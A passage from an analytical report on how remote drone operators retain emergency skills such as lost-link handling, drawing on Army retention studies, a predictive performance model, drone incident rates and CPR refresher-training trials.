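On these ratings, fewer than one operator in ten could handle a lost link from memory two months after last practicing it, and somewhat more than half could do so with a checklist. Both figures are much lower than the 78 percent of trainees in the earlier example who still passed after six months, partly because the Army's standard was stricter. It counted soldiers as able only if they made no errors and met any time limit, whereas those trainees could drop points and still pass. In the first year of the project, vehicle mechanics who returned after two months averaged less than one error per task, but a single error is enough to fail.

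The result also depends heavily on how raters answer two questions. If they judge the 15-second limit difficult to meet, the scores fall by 35 points, and the eight-week predictions become zero from memory and 23 percent with the checklist. If they decide instead that a fixed rule such as "return after 15 seconds" makes the thinking simple, the scores rise by 25 points and the predictions become 33 and 83 percent. Two sensible raters could therefore disagree about whether the drill needs practice every month or twice a year.

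Under the manual's instructions, raters judge a task as soldiers would be tested on it, not as they would perform it in the field. Even a correct prediction would therefore describe performance on a scheduled check, which overstates readiness for an unannounced failure.

### How well the Army's predictions held up

Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues (1985, *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills*) built the questionnaire from ratings and test results for 54 tasks, 27 from infantry work and 27 from basic training. They set its points so that each task's total would match, as closely as possible, the percentage of soldiers who passed that task two months after training. The ratings explained 79 percent of the variance between tasks, but a formula tends to do well on the data used to build it.

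In a harder test, about 140 artillery soldiers at Fort Ord, California, were trained on 22 tasks and retested every two months. Five members of the project staff rated the tasks. The table compares the average pass rates, and the last column was calculated from the results for individual tasks.

| Test | Correlation, predicted and actual | Average predicted | Average actual | Typical error per task |
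|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (about 2 months) | 0.91 | 71% | 75% | 9 points |
| Second (about 4 months) | 0.61 | 53% | 60% | 19 points |
| Third (about 6 months) | 0.71 | 41% | 79% | not meaningful |

The questionnaire ranked tasks well, correctly placing selecting a powder charge among the easiest to retain and aligning the gun's telescope among the hardest. It was less accurate at predicting actual pass rates. Rose and colleagues predicted that 65 percent of soldiers could set up the collimator, an aiming device, after two months, but 95 percent could. At the second test they expected 37 percent to select the right ammunition, and only 9 percent did. Their predictions were close for establishing communications, the task most like a remote operator's work, with 75 percent predicted and 77 percent actual at two months, and 56 and 62 percent at four.

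The soldiers had improved by the third test, whereas the formula predicts steady forgetting. Many had taken the earlier tests, and some had trained or fired live ammunition in between, so they were no longer unpracticed. The six-month predictions therefore remain untested, as do all the values in the 26-week and 52-week columns above.

The Fort Ord test was also only partly independent. Rose and colleagues call it a true test because they had not used the artillery tasks to set the points, but they chose the time formula from several dozen candidates by comparing each with the artillery soldiers' results at two and four months. They also found that the questionnaire was too optimistic about tasks with time limits, so they added the time-limit question and recalculated all the points with the artillery tasks included. The final version therefore had no test on new tasks.

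The checklist points are the weakest part of this prediction for an operator of uncrewed aircraft. Only 5 of the original 54 tasks used any job aid. None had an excellent one, so Rose and colleagues set the points for an excellent aid equal to the value of the questions a rater skips after choosing that answer. None of the 54 tasks required very complex thinking. The predicted jump from 8 to 58 percent is a reasonable guess about the benefit of a checklist, but the Army data barely support it.

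Rose and colleagues also tried to predict retention from soldiers' first attempts during training. This worked almost as well as the ratings, with correlations of 0.80, 0.64 and 0.75 at the three tests. The ratings explained 82 percent of the variance at two months, and adding first-attempt scores explained only another 7 percent. The Army preferred ratings because they cost far less than testing soldiers. A drone company that trains people in a simulator already has the first-attempt scores.

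Neither measure predicts which people will forget. Soldiers with higher aptitude scores tended to do slightly better, but the relationship was too weak to justify adjusting the predictions. CNA's *Measuring Learning Transfer* summarizes the Army research and describes a similar effort for the US Navy's initial training, where sailors may lose a skill before they ever use it. Remote operators may likewise forget the procedure for a lost link before they need it, but a rating of the task cannot show which operators have already forgotten it.

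### An equation for each trainee

The Predictive Performance Equation uses a person's own practice record to predict their performance. Gluck, Jastrzembski and Krusmark, three of its developers, say it combines three regularities: people perform better with more practice, they get worse as time passes, and they retain more when their practice is spread out. Walsh, Gluck and colleagues (2018) describe the equation in *Evaluating the Theoretic Adequacy and Applied Potential of Computational Models* and judge it against five theoretical and five practical criteria.

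The central quantity is activation, M, which represents how strongly a person holds the skill:

M = N^c × T^(−d)

N is the number of practice sessions so far, and c sets how much each further session helps. T is the age of the practice and d is the rate of decay. The second factor is a power function, whereas the Army formula is exponential.

Since people practice on several occasions, T has to combine several ages. It is a weighted average in which recent sessions count more:

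T = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ, where wᵢ = tᵢ^(−x) / (t₁^(−x) + … + tₙ^(−x))

Each t is the time since one session, and x sets how strongly the weights favor the recent ones. The decay rate depends on the gaps between sessions:

d = b + m × average of 1 / ln(gap + e)

Here b is a minimum rate of decay, m sets how much spacing matters, ln is the natural logarithm, and e is about 2.718, which stops the logarithm from falling below 1. Long gaps make the fraction small, so skills that people practiced at wide intervals fade more slowly. The last equation turns activation into expected performance, P, between 0 and 1:

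P = 1 / (1 + exp((τ − M) / s))

The threshold τ is the activation at which P is one half, and s controls how sharply performance changes around τ. Researchers usually fix c at 0.1 and x at 0.6 and estimate b, m, τ and s from past scores.

Suppose two remote operators each practice the lost-link drill four times, one on consecutive days and the other at 30-day intervals. With time in days and invented values of b = 0.04, m = 0.08, τ = 0.7 and s = 0.08, the equation gives the first operator a score of 0.99 and the second 0.97 on the day after the last session. Six months later the predicted scores are 0.44 and 0.81. An examiner who tested both operators at the end of training would see almost no difference.

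Most of the applied evidence comes from CPR. Researchers tested and retrained people in CPR over four sessions, weeks to months apart, and the equation predicted their long-term performance. Scores on tests of rhythmic tapping, word-pair learning and general cognitive ability showed no relation to how well people learned or retained CPR. This supports basing predictions on a person's record on the task itself rather than on a general aptitude test.

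Developers have also built the equation into a scheduling tool, the Predictive Performance Optimizer. In *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned nursing students to four initial sessions at short intervals (1 or 7 days) or long ones (30 or 90 days), and to a year of refreshers every three months, every six months, or whenever the tool prescribed. A trial like this compares schedules, and a personalized schedule could work well even if the predicted scores were somewhat off, as long as they put the refreshers at about the right time.

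The equation would be harder to use for a lost link than for CPR. It predicts a single score between 0 and 1, and the standard version does not handle response times, so it would miss a loss of skill that only made the operator slower. Researchers have tried to fix this by combining speed and accuracy into one score or by rescaling the times. A single score also does not show which step the operator has become worse at, so a company would need separate predictions for noticing the failure, sending the command and making the call.

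The fitted values are also hard to interpret. Different combinations of b, m, τ and s can fit the same few scores almost equally well, so a high b need not mean that the operator forgets quickly. Those combinations may still predict different performance a year later, which is what a company would most want to know.

### Air traffic controllers

Neither method has much to do with watching a screen, which is most of a remote operator's job. The nearest match is a small study at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (Ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, 2022) used a model from earlier Dutch defense research. In the model, performance declines without practice and recovers with training, and more experienced people retain their skills for longer. The rate of decline also depends on the quality of the training, the task, personal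 factors and the conditions. The model is too general to give a pass rate for one procedure.

Five military controllers each handled a busy approach scenario in a radar simulator. At the end, the system that guides aircraft down to the runway failed, and the controller had to guide an aircraft in by radar instead. Like responding to a lost link, this procedure is important but unfamiliar, because controllers rarely need it, according to experts. After the first session, controllers who performed below standard had to train until an instructor scored them at least 6 out of 10. All five then went two to four months without practice before a second session.

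Ten Hove and colleagues focused on situational assessment, a controller's understanding of what the traffic is doing. They recorded the radar display, tracked the controllers' eyes, and collected ratings from the instructor and the controllers. They report no significant differences between the two sessions, but they did no statistical testing because they had only five participants, so this is not evidence that the skill lasts. Two of the controllers also kept working with live traffic during the break, and one of them used the radar procedure.

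Two of the five controllers in the first session needed extra training. One was the most experienced, an instructor who had not handled complex traffic or used the radar procedure for 18 months. The other had been working live traffic and had used the procedure only four months earlier. A novice instructor who had not used it for two years met the standard. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but a schedule based only on time since last practice would have ranked at least one of them wrongly.

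The most useful idea for remote operators is eye tracking. The researchers suggest that changes in how a controller scans the screen could indicate skill decay. If so, a company could check for decay during ordinary shifts, without staging an emergency. But a controller's scan may also change because they have become more efficient or are tired, and nobody has yet shown that the change comes before worse performance in a contingency.

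### What a drone company would have to record

The Army questionnaire needs the least data. The company would write down the steps, the pass standard and the time limit, then ask several people who know the procedure to answer the questions about it separately. Rose and colleagues used the most common answer to each question. The company should then check the result on its own operators by training 20 of them to the same standard and scoring their first attempt eight weeks later. With 20 people, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, so the test could distinguish a true pass rate of 8 percent from one of 58 percent, but not 58 percent from 71 percent.

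That test could also replace the ratings. If 12 of the 20 pass after eight weeks, the formula gives 36 percent after 16 weeks, regardless of the ratings. The company should still retest a second group at 16 weeks, because the exponential shape is the least certain part of the method at longer intervals.

The Predictive Performance Equation needs the date and an objective score for every practice session each operator completes, preferably with gaps of different lengths between sessions. According to *Personalizing training to acquire and sustain competence*, the scheduling tool relies on performance data captured in simulation, which a ground-station simulator could log automatically. The company should record each operator's first attempt in a session separately from later ones, and log response time even though the standard equation ignores it. The equation has four values to estimate,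 so an operator who drills once a year would need four years to produce that many scores. At first, the company would have to pool data from many operators and give up much of the personalization.

The Dutch approach requires a baseline for each operator, including instructor ratings against a fixed standard and a record of where the operator looks. Without eye trackers, the software could log which aircraft the operator selects and how often, but this would miss anything they only look at. The company would also need to know when each operator last handled each kind of contingency, in a drill or in flight, which flight hours do not show.

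## How often a real contingency occurs, and how much skill remains when it does

An operator's skill at handling a lost link fades with the time since they last used it, and handling a real contingency counts as use. Someone who deals with a lost link every week hardly needs a refresher, while someone who deals with one every three years depends almost entirely on training. To place remote operators between these extremes, we need to know how many events require human action per aircraft-hour (one hour flown by one aircraft). No drone company or regulator appears to publish this rate. They publish figures on crashes, parachute landings or time without a full signal, and these figures differ by a factor of 50 or more.

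### What drone companies publish

The most recent figures come from the drone manufacturer Skydio. Its *Reliability dashboard* (2026) records one incident per 2,633 flights across nearly 400,000 customer flights of the X10 drone between April and June 2026. Skydio attributes one incident per 5,124 flights to technical malfunctions, one per 6,653 to human factors and one per 29,712 to the environment, mainly bird strikes. Most of the human-factor incidents were crashes after the pilot had switched off obstacle avoidance, or damage during take-off and landing. Because the pilot's action helped cause these incidents, they provide little evidence of how well pilots respond when something else goes wrong.

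Nearly half of the flights started from a dock, a base station that launches and receives the drone. These flights are closer to remote supervision, and Skydio reports that they were three times as reliable as flights with a hand controller. About 99.91 percent of dock landings succeeded, so roughly one in 1,100 ended somewhere else, usually at a safe alternate site or beside the dock. These off-dock landings were several times as common as incidents, but Skydio does not report what share of them required a person to act.

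Zipline's delivery drones carry a parachute that lowers the aircraft when it cannot continue. Before the company began flying in the United States, its chief executive, Keller Rinaudo, told Ackerman (*Zipline Emphasizes Safety With Its Delivery Drones in Preparation for U.S. Operations*) that the parachute deployed on about one flight in a thousand in Rwanda. He expected the rate to fall to one in two thousand by the end of that year.

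Nobody outside the company can check whether the rate has improved since. DroneXL's *Zipline* (2026), a profile on a drone news site, reports that Zipline did not answer when asked in September 2026 how many parachutes it deploys per 1,000 flights. It lists two parachute landings in Texas that summer, one on a residential street about three feet from a parked pickup and the other in the southbound lanes of a highway. Nobody was hurt, and Zipline has not disclosed the cause of either landing.

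Other delivery companies have published less. DroneXL's *Drone Delivery Tracker* (2026) quotes totals of more than a million deliveries for Wing, owned by Google's parent company, and more than 70,000 flights for Amazon. Neither company answered DroneXL's safety questions. Amazon mentioned two encounters with crewed aircraft, which would be about one per 35,000 flights if both figures cover the same period, but it does not give the period. The tracker lists nine Amazon incidents in one place and seven in another. It lists none for Wing, but DroneXL had not finished searching. DroneXL chose not to calculate incident rates because the companies' totals and its list of US incidents cover different places and periods.

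### Lost links

Verizon measured control links over its cellular network during test flights for the FAA. In late 2021, the control link was fully connected 99.086 percent of the time over 37 flight hours (*FAA Skyward MOA Bimonthly Report*, 2022). In a second campaign that winter, it was fully connected 98.22 percent of the time over 165 hours (a separate 2022 report with the same title).

The missing 1.78 percent amounts to about three hours, and its effect on an operator depends on how long each gap lasted. If every gap lasted 15 seconds, the point at which Langley's operators must order a return, there were about 700 gaps, or more than four per flight hour. If every gap lasted five minutes, there were about 35. The gaps could also have been partial, with the aircraft still able to receive commands. An availability figure is not enough to distinguish gaps the software can handle from contingencies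 that require a person to act.

Military accident records go back further and include flight hours, but only for large aircraft. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) reports that the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper had four Class A mishaps in 292,000 flight hours in the 2017 fiscal year, or about 1.4 per 100,000 hours. Class A, the most serious category, includes any accident costing at least $2 million. A lost link was one of several common factors in Reaper and Predator accidents. More recently, Task & Purpose counted 12 Reapers lost in non-combat accidents in reports going back to 2021, but did not give the hours flown.

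These figures leave out every lost link that ended safely and include some that no operator could have rescued. The U.S. Air Force investigated one such accident, which caused a loss of $21.5 million. A Reaper had been on the runway for three seconds when the ground station lost its uplink. By the time the crew heard a loud beep and saw a red warning, the aircraft had already switched to its automatic lost-link program.

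### What regulators collect

The FAA is better placed than any company to calculate a contingency rate, because it receives reports from many companies. In the first phase of BEYOND, its programme for testing drone operations with state, local and tribal governments, participants made more than 70,000 flights, 48,000 of them beyond visual line of sight, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*. Participants also use the FAA's *UAS Flight Anomaly Report* to report minor unexpected events during normal operations, which would show how often operators have to step in. But the FAA describes the submissions as "not statistical in nature", and the published flight total comes without a count of anomalies.

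FAA approvals for flights beyond visual line of sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, according to an audit by the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported by DRONELIFE (2025). The auditors criticized the data the FAA receives from its drone partnerships and recommended that the agency validate it. The FAA agreed, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*.

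### Which events need a person

Even a reliable count of abnormal events would overstate how often operators act, because the aircraft handles many of them. Zipline told DroneXL that the aircraft itself determines when to deploy the parachute. Wing writes in *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* that its drones can abort a delivery, fly home or make a slow controlled landing.

In a test flight in March 2025, Zipline staff deliberately cut power to one of a drone's motors. The drone returned to its dock with difficulty but could not complete the last manoeuvre, so its software triggered a parachute landing. The remote pilot's job was to alert the ground team, while other software started the company's incident response. In such a case the operator needs no flying skill but does need to remember to make the call, and pilots forget arbitrary details of that kind early.

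The table converts the published figures to a common unit. Skydio does not state the length of its flights, so the first row assumes 15 to 30 minutes. The second row uses Zipline's worldwide totals of 140 million miles and 2.5 million deliveries, an average of 56 miles, or about an hour, per delivery.

| Source of the figure | Events counted | Rough rate per 100,000 aircraft-hours |
|---|---|---|
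| Skydio, 2026 | Incidents, such as crashes and bird strikes | 75 to 150 |
| Zipline in Rwanda, via Ackerman | Parachute landings | 100 |
| US Air Force Reapers, via Air Force Times | The most serious accidents | 1.4 |

The first two figures come from the companies themselves, and none of the three counts events in which a remote operator had to act. If parachute landings occurred 100 times per 100,000 hours and software fully handled 99 of every 100, one event per 100,000 hours would need a person. That is a convenient starting value, but nobody has measured the share that software handles, so the true rate could easily be ten times higher or lower.

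### From a rate to an operator's year

An operator's exposure is the number of such events they can expect in a year:

events per year = supervision ratio × console hours per year × events per aircraft-hour

An operator who supervises 20 aircraft for 1,500 hours a year accumulates 30,000 aircraft-hours. At one event per 100,000 aircraft-hours, the operator would see an average of 0.3 events a year, or one every three years and four months. If events occur independently and at a steady rate, the probability of seeing none in a year is e^(−0.3), or 74 percent. About 22 percent of operators would see none in five years. A company with 50 such operators would still have about 15 events a year, so it could measure the rate long before most of its operators had seen one.

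The number of aircraft each pilot supervises varies widely. *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026), presented at a conference in May 2026, lists Wing's approved ratios as 32 aircraft per pilot under its US air carrier certificate, 50 in Australia and 100 under the FAA's rules for small drones. The next table shows events per operator in a year of 1,500 console hours, with the share of operators who see none in brackets.

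| Aircraft per operator | 1 event per 100,000 hours | 10 per 100,000 | 100 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 (99%) | 0.15 (86%) | 1.5 (22%) |
| 20 | 0.3 (74%) | 3 (5%) | 30 (0%) |
| 32 | 0.48 (62%) | 4.8 (1%) | 48 (0%) |
| 100 | 1.5 (22%) | 15 (0%) | 150 (0%) |

These figures probably overstate an operator's exposure at a given approved ratio, because the ratios are maximums and a delivery drone spends part of the day on the ground. If only 10 of 32 aircraft are in the air on average, the operator's exposure is less than a third of the figure in the table.

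Real contingencies can also arrive together, as when a cellular outage or a storm front affects ten aircraft at once, which gives each operator fewer occasions to practice. If all events came in groups of ten, the operator in the first example would face an emergency 0.03 times a year on average instead of 0.3, and 97 percent of such operators would see none in a given year.

Handling a lost link does little to refresh an operator's response to a failed motor, so the relevant rate for each drill is how often that kind of contingency occurs. If the 0.3 events a year were spread evenly over the seven kinds, an operator would meet each kind about once in 23 years.

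### The time since last practice

The next step is to find how long the operator has gone without practice when an event occurs. No published study of remote operators estimates this, so the calculation here is original. It combines the exposure formula with Tatel's accuracy line.

Suppose refreshers come every T months, real events arrive at random at an average rate of m per month, and either one fully restores the skill. An operator has gone at least a months without practice only if both of the following hold:

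- The last refresher was at least a months ago. An event can strike at any point between two refreshers, so the probability is 1 − a/T.
- No real event has occurred in those a months. The probability is e^(−ma).

Multiplying the two gives the probability of at least a months without practice:

P = (1 − a/T) × e^(−ma)

Adding this up over every value of a from 0 to T (an integral) gives the mean time since last practice:

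mean = 1/m − (1 − e^(−mT)) / (m²T)

With 0.3 events a year, m is 0.025 per month. For annual refreshers, T is 12 and the mean gap is 40 − 34.6, or about 5.4 months. Without any real events it would be six months, half the interval between refreshers, so real contingencies shorten it by little more than two weeks. The assumption that a real event fully restores the skill hardly matters at this rate, because the mean gap would still be only six months if it restored nothing.

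The time since an operator last practiced varies widely around the mean. With annual refreshers, about one event in five would occur more than nine months after the operator's last practice, and a few would occur in the week after a course.

### How much skill remains

Tatel's line for accuracy gives the share of the acquisition gain left after t months as roughly 0.84 − 0.053t, which is 55 percent at 5.4 months. With quarterly refreshers, the mean time since the last refresher is about 1.5 months, and 76 percent remains. The next table repeats the calculation for different numbers of relevant events.

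| Events per operator per year | Annual refreshers: mean interval | Annual: gain left | Quarterly refreshers: mean interval | Quarterly: gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 5.9 months | 53% | 1.5 months | 76% |
| 0.3 | 5.4 months | 55% | 1.5 months | 76% |
| 1.5 | 3.9 months | 64% | 1.3 months | 77% |
| 3 | 2.7 months | 70% | 1.2 months | 78% |
| 30 | 0.4 months | 82% | 0.3 months | 82% |

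Cutting the rate from 0.3 events a year to 0.03 lowers the retained gain by only two percentage points. At such rates, the operator's competence depends on training alone, and uncertainty about the true rate matters little. Real events start to maintain the skill when an operator faces the same kind of contingency more than about once a year. At 30 events a year, refreshers add almost nothing, but a contingency that frequent is closer to routine work than to an emergency.

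The trainees in the earlier example have a pass rate of 93 percent on the last day of the course. At the mean interval, about 79 percent would pass with annual refreshers and 87 percent with quarterly ones.

### Changing the curve and the task

The choice of retention curve affects these estimates less than the choice of refresher interval does. The table uses the three curves that pass through 68 percent at three months, with 0.3 events a year, and averages each curve over all the possible intervals.

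| Curve | Annual refreshers | Quarterly refreshers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55% | 76% |
| Exponential | 55% | 83% |
| Power function | 64% | 80% |

The linear curve gives the lowest retention for quarterly refreshers because it starts at 84 percent. Even so, retention is 16 to 28 percentage points higher with quarterly refreshers on all three curves. The curves agree this closely because refreshers keep every interval under a year, where the curves are closest.

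How much skill remains depends on the type of task. On Tatel's line for laboratory tasks, accuracy is down by about one standard deviation at the mean interval for annual refreshers and by 0.35 for quarterly ones, which gives pass rates of 69 and 87 percent, respectively, for the same trainees. The line for military and transport tasks is flat, so accuracy is down by 0.22 standard deviations on either schedule and about 90 percent would pass. Nobody has measured which line a lost-link drill follows, but if it fades like a military task, quarterly refreshers would preserve no more accuracy than annual ones.

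The Army's questionnaire gives much lower estimates. Its formula counts only error-free performance, so its results are not directly comparable with the share of gain retained. For the lost-link procedure with a very good checklist, the formula implies that 31 percent of operators would respond correctly with annual refreshers and 67 percent with quarterly ones. For operators working from memory, the figures are 8 and 25 percent. The annual figures rely on the formula's predictions beyond four months, which are untested.

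None of these estimates includes surprise, which lowered the performance of the pilots tested by Landman and colleagues by between 0.61 and 1.23 standard deviations. If the effects of surprise and forgetting add together, the trainees' pass rate would fall from 79 percent to between 34 and 58 percent with annual refreshers, and from 87 percent to between 46 and 70 percent with quarterly ones. Surprise may affect remote operators less than it affected those pilots, but the calculation gives no reason to expect an operator trained once a year to handle a rare contingency as well as they did at the end of the course.

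### More aircraft per operator

An operator who supervises more aircraft has more real events to learn from. If events occur once per 100,000 aircraft-hours and refreshers are annual, an operator with 20 aircraft will on average have gone 5.4 months without practice when an event occurs, compared with 3.9 months for an operator with 100 aircraft. For the trainees in the example, this shorter gap would lower the chance of failing an event from about 21 to 17 percent.

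That benefit is small, and an operator with more aircraft can give each one less attention. Without an alarm, an operator who spends three seconds checking each aircraft would notice a lost link within Langley's 15-second limit one time in 20 with 100 aircraft, and one time in four with 20. The additional practice cannot make up for the slower detection. An alarm can, but it would also help the operator with 20 aircraft.

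Some evidence suggests that supervising more aircraft need not harm a pilot's performance, and *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) concludes that its results "debunk" the theory that it does. In its 60-minute trials, pilots supervised many delivery drones while one or two crewed aircraft approached or the weather turned bad. They interacted with largely the same things across trials, although unexpected events changed how often they did so.

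That conclusion may hold for workload, but the trials could not show how well pilots respond after months in which nothing has gone wrong. Pilots in those conditions met an unexpected event within an hour, while an operator with 0.3 events a year meets one about every 5,000 hours at the console.

Higher ratios also concentrate the consequences of forgetting. One operator whose skill has faded is a weak point for 100 aircraft instead of 20.

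### More reliable aircraft

Greater reliability means fewer contingencies, but also less practice for operators in handling them. Operators might become so rusty that the remaining contingencies turn out worse. The table shows whether this happens when operators each supervise 20 aircraft and train once a year, with the same trainees and pass mark as before.

| Events per 100,000 aircraft-hours | Events per 100 operators per year | Chance of failing an event | Failed events per 100 operators per year |
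|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 15% | 45 |
| 1 | 30 | 21% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 22% | 0.7 |

The first tenfold improvement in reliability cuts failed events by a factor of only about seven, because operators get less practice. The second cuts them by a factor of almost ten, because annual training keeps every operator within a year of their last practice and so the chance of failure cannot rise much above 22 percent. As long as refreshers continue, more reliable aircraft are safer overall, even though operators are slightly less prepared for each remaining contingency.

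The result depends on the refreshers. Without them, the mean time since last practice is 1/m, which is 4 months at the highest rate in the table, 40 at the middle one and 400 at the lowest. Tatel's data do not extend to 40 months, but a study Tatel cites suggests the risk: only 5 percent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certifying. If a company dropped refreshers because of a good safety record, most of its operators would eventually face their first contingency remembering little of the drill.

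## How often practice must be repeated, and what kind works

Nobody appears to have published a trial of refresher training for remote operators. The best substitute is CPR, an emergency procedure that many people learn and few use often, because researchers have compared practice schedules for it in randomized trials. CPR is only a partial match because it is mostly physical technique, which a manikin can measure and correct on the spot, and most of the trials offer little evidence about noticing a fault or deciding what to do about it.

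### Monthly, quarterly and yearly practice

Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, randomly assigned participants to practice CPR every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months for a year. In each session, they practiced on a manikin in two-minute stints, with visual feedback and coaching, until they reached an excellent standard or had tried three times. Excellent meant that at least 90 percent of chest compressions had the right depth and rate and a complete release. The table gives the share of the 167 people analyzed who met this standard at 12 months.

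| Practice interval | Excellent CPR at 12 months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice clearly beat the other schedules. The other three are harder to rank because, with about 42 people per group, the margin of error is 11 to 13 percentage points. The monthly group also had far more practice in total and had presumably practiced more recently before the final test, so the trial can't separate the effect of the interval from that of the amount. Attendance fell as sessions became more frequent, according to the American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), a guideline on resuscitation training, so the people who finished the monthly schedule may have been more motivated than the rest.

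In a Brazilian trial, *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025), 23 medical students practiced every three months and 20 every six. Six months after the start, the groups did not differ, with a median score of 98 percent in both. Scores that high leave little room for a difference, and Silva and colleagues counted each student's best result from up to three attempts, which hides any skill lost before the first. The students had also performed real CPR a median of 2.5 times in the six months before the study, and few remote operators could have that much real experience with a lost link. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that practicing every six months may be enough, although Anderson and colleagues also found little difference between three and six months.

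Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, kept the amount of practice constant. They randomly assigned 475 nursing students to four sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart, and 396 finished. Each session began with a test without feedback. The table gives the average scores on these tests; the pass mark was 75.

| Gap between sessions | Chest compressions, session 1 | Chest compressions, session 4 | Ventilations, session 1 | Ventilations, session 4 |
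|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 62 | 90 | 18 | 88 |
| 1 week | 55 | 88 | 16 | 85 |
| 1 month | 55 | 83 | 18 | 78 |
| 3 months | 60 | 81 | 23 | 68 |

All of these students already held a basic life support certificate, yet on average they failed both parts of the first test. By the fourth session, students who practiced quarterly passed on compressions but still fell short on ventilations, which they had done much worse at the start. A company therefore should not assume that one practice interval will suit all its drills.

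The trial is a poor guide to retention, however, because students in the daily group took their fourth test one day after their third session, while those in the quarterly group had waited three months. Daily practice gets people to a standard quickly, but the trial included no later test of who kept it. The Predictive Performance Equation implies that the ranking could reverse within months. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* (Lee, 2026) cites the trial as showing better retention at three months with spaced than with massed training. But the 2020 article describes no such follow-up, and its daily group, the closest to massed practice, finished with the highest scores. Lee's wider conclusion, that spaced training generally improves retention, is based on 20 studies that were too varied to pool.

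### Short scenarios against a full day

The trial most relevant to remote operators scored more than physical technique. Moll, Riessen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training versus annual full-day training*, randomly divided 35 German ambulance staff into two groups. One group took a single full-day course. The other had about two hours of instruction and practice, then one 10-to-15-minute scenario every four weeks. A year later, pairs of participants were filmed handling a simulated cardiac arrest, and six experts who did not know which group they were watching rated the videos on 29 items from 1 to 5.

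| Measure after 12 months | Monthly scenarios | One full day |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Rating for non-technical skills | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Time to start CPR | 13 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Time to start the first heart-rhythm analysis | 29 seconds | 45 seconds |

The non-technical skills included situational awareness, decision-making and communication, which make up most of a lost-link response. Monthly practice improved them more than it improved chest compressions. It also took less time, roughly four to five hours over the year compared with a full working day for the staff who trained once. Both groups felt equally confident afterwards, so the staff who trained once did not seem to notice that their skills were weaker.

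The size of the advantage is doubtful because the test used the same scenario that the monthly group had rehearsed all year. An operator who drills one lost-link script every month would probably do well on that script too, but the trial can't show how well they would handle a different one. The trial was also small, with only 13 videos.

### What the guidelines recommend

The American Heart Association gives its strongest class of recommendation to booster sessions after a conventional course, citing seven randomized trials of boosters at intervals of one to six months, but it does not recommend a specific interval. International reviewers have not settled on one either. Their last full review of spaced learning, ILCOR's *Spaced versus massed learning in resuscitation training* (2020), covered 17 studies, 13 of them randomized, and described their results without calculating a pooled effect.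 Greif, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did not include the topic in their review, *Education, Implementation, and Teams*.

*What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining in CPR for children, found that most researchers chose refreshers at least once a month, which generally improved performance in simulations. Less frequent refreshers gave mixed results. Sessions ranged from two minutes to three and a half hours, and as little as two minutes a month showed some promise. According to the review, frequent sessions can also lead many people to drop out.

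*Preservation of Basic Life Support Competencies Among Certified First Responders*, published in June 2026, however, found no significant loss of skill among newly certified responders after one year, whether or not they had attended a cardiac arrest. More senior responders did worse on the practical test, mainly those who had attended no cardiac arrest since their last certification. Those who had attended at least one did about as well as the new responders, which fits the benefit of occasional use in Tatel's meta-analysis. Because the senior and new responders were different people, comparing them can't show that anyone's skill declined. But initial certification was much more extensive than the yearly refresher, and the study suggests that a thorough first course may preserve skills for a year.

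### Training past the first faultless run

Many courses stop when a trainee first meets the standard. Overlearning is practice beyond that point. If an operator first completes the lost-link drill without error on the sixth run, 100 percent overlearning means six more runs.

Schendel and Hagman (1982), in *On Sustaining Procedural Skills Over a Prolonged Retention Interval*, tested the timing of extra practice with soldiers who learned to take apart and reassemble a machine gun. All of them practiced until they made no errors. One group then did 100 percent overlearning immediately, a second did its extra practice halfway through an eight-week break, and a third did none. At eight weeks, both groups with extra practice made far fewer errors than the third. Overlearning worked at least as well as the refresher and is much easier to organize, because the soldiers, instructor and gun are already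 in the same place.

The task closely resembles the fixed parts of a lost-link drill, such as switching to the backup station and sending the return command. It is less like the parts that require judgement, such as deciding whether traffic makes a return unsafe. Eight weeks is also a short interval, so the experiment does not show whether overlearning would still make a difference after a year.

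Overlearning may also help with speed, which tends to keep improving after accuracy has levelled off.

### Spreading practice out

Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007), in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, used a task closer to remote supervision than tasks involving CPR or machine guns. Their 192 participants commanded ships and aircraft in a naval warfare simulation that required them to divide their attention, set priorities and respond to attacks. One group trained over two weeks, and the other completed the same sessions in one week. After eight weeks without practice, everyone replayed the mission from their last training session.

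The two groups had reached similar levels in training, but the two-week group retained more and showed no skill decay. The advantage was modest, with the schedule accounting for about 4 percent of the variance in scores, and it disappeared on a mission that participants had never seen. After one more practice session, the groups no longer differed reliably. Arthur and colleagues conclude that spreading training out may not be worth the trouble if people will get a refresher before they need the skill, but that it should be considered for those who must act without warning, a group that includes remote operators.

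The two-week group had eight breaks between sessions and the one-week group had four. Arthur and colleagues suggest that people forgot a little in each break, relearned it in the next session, and so got used to recovering the skill. If so, the reteaching that Revesz and colleagues had to do at Langley may have made the skill last longer, although nobody tested the trainees later.

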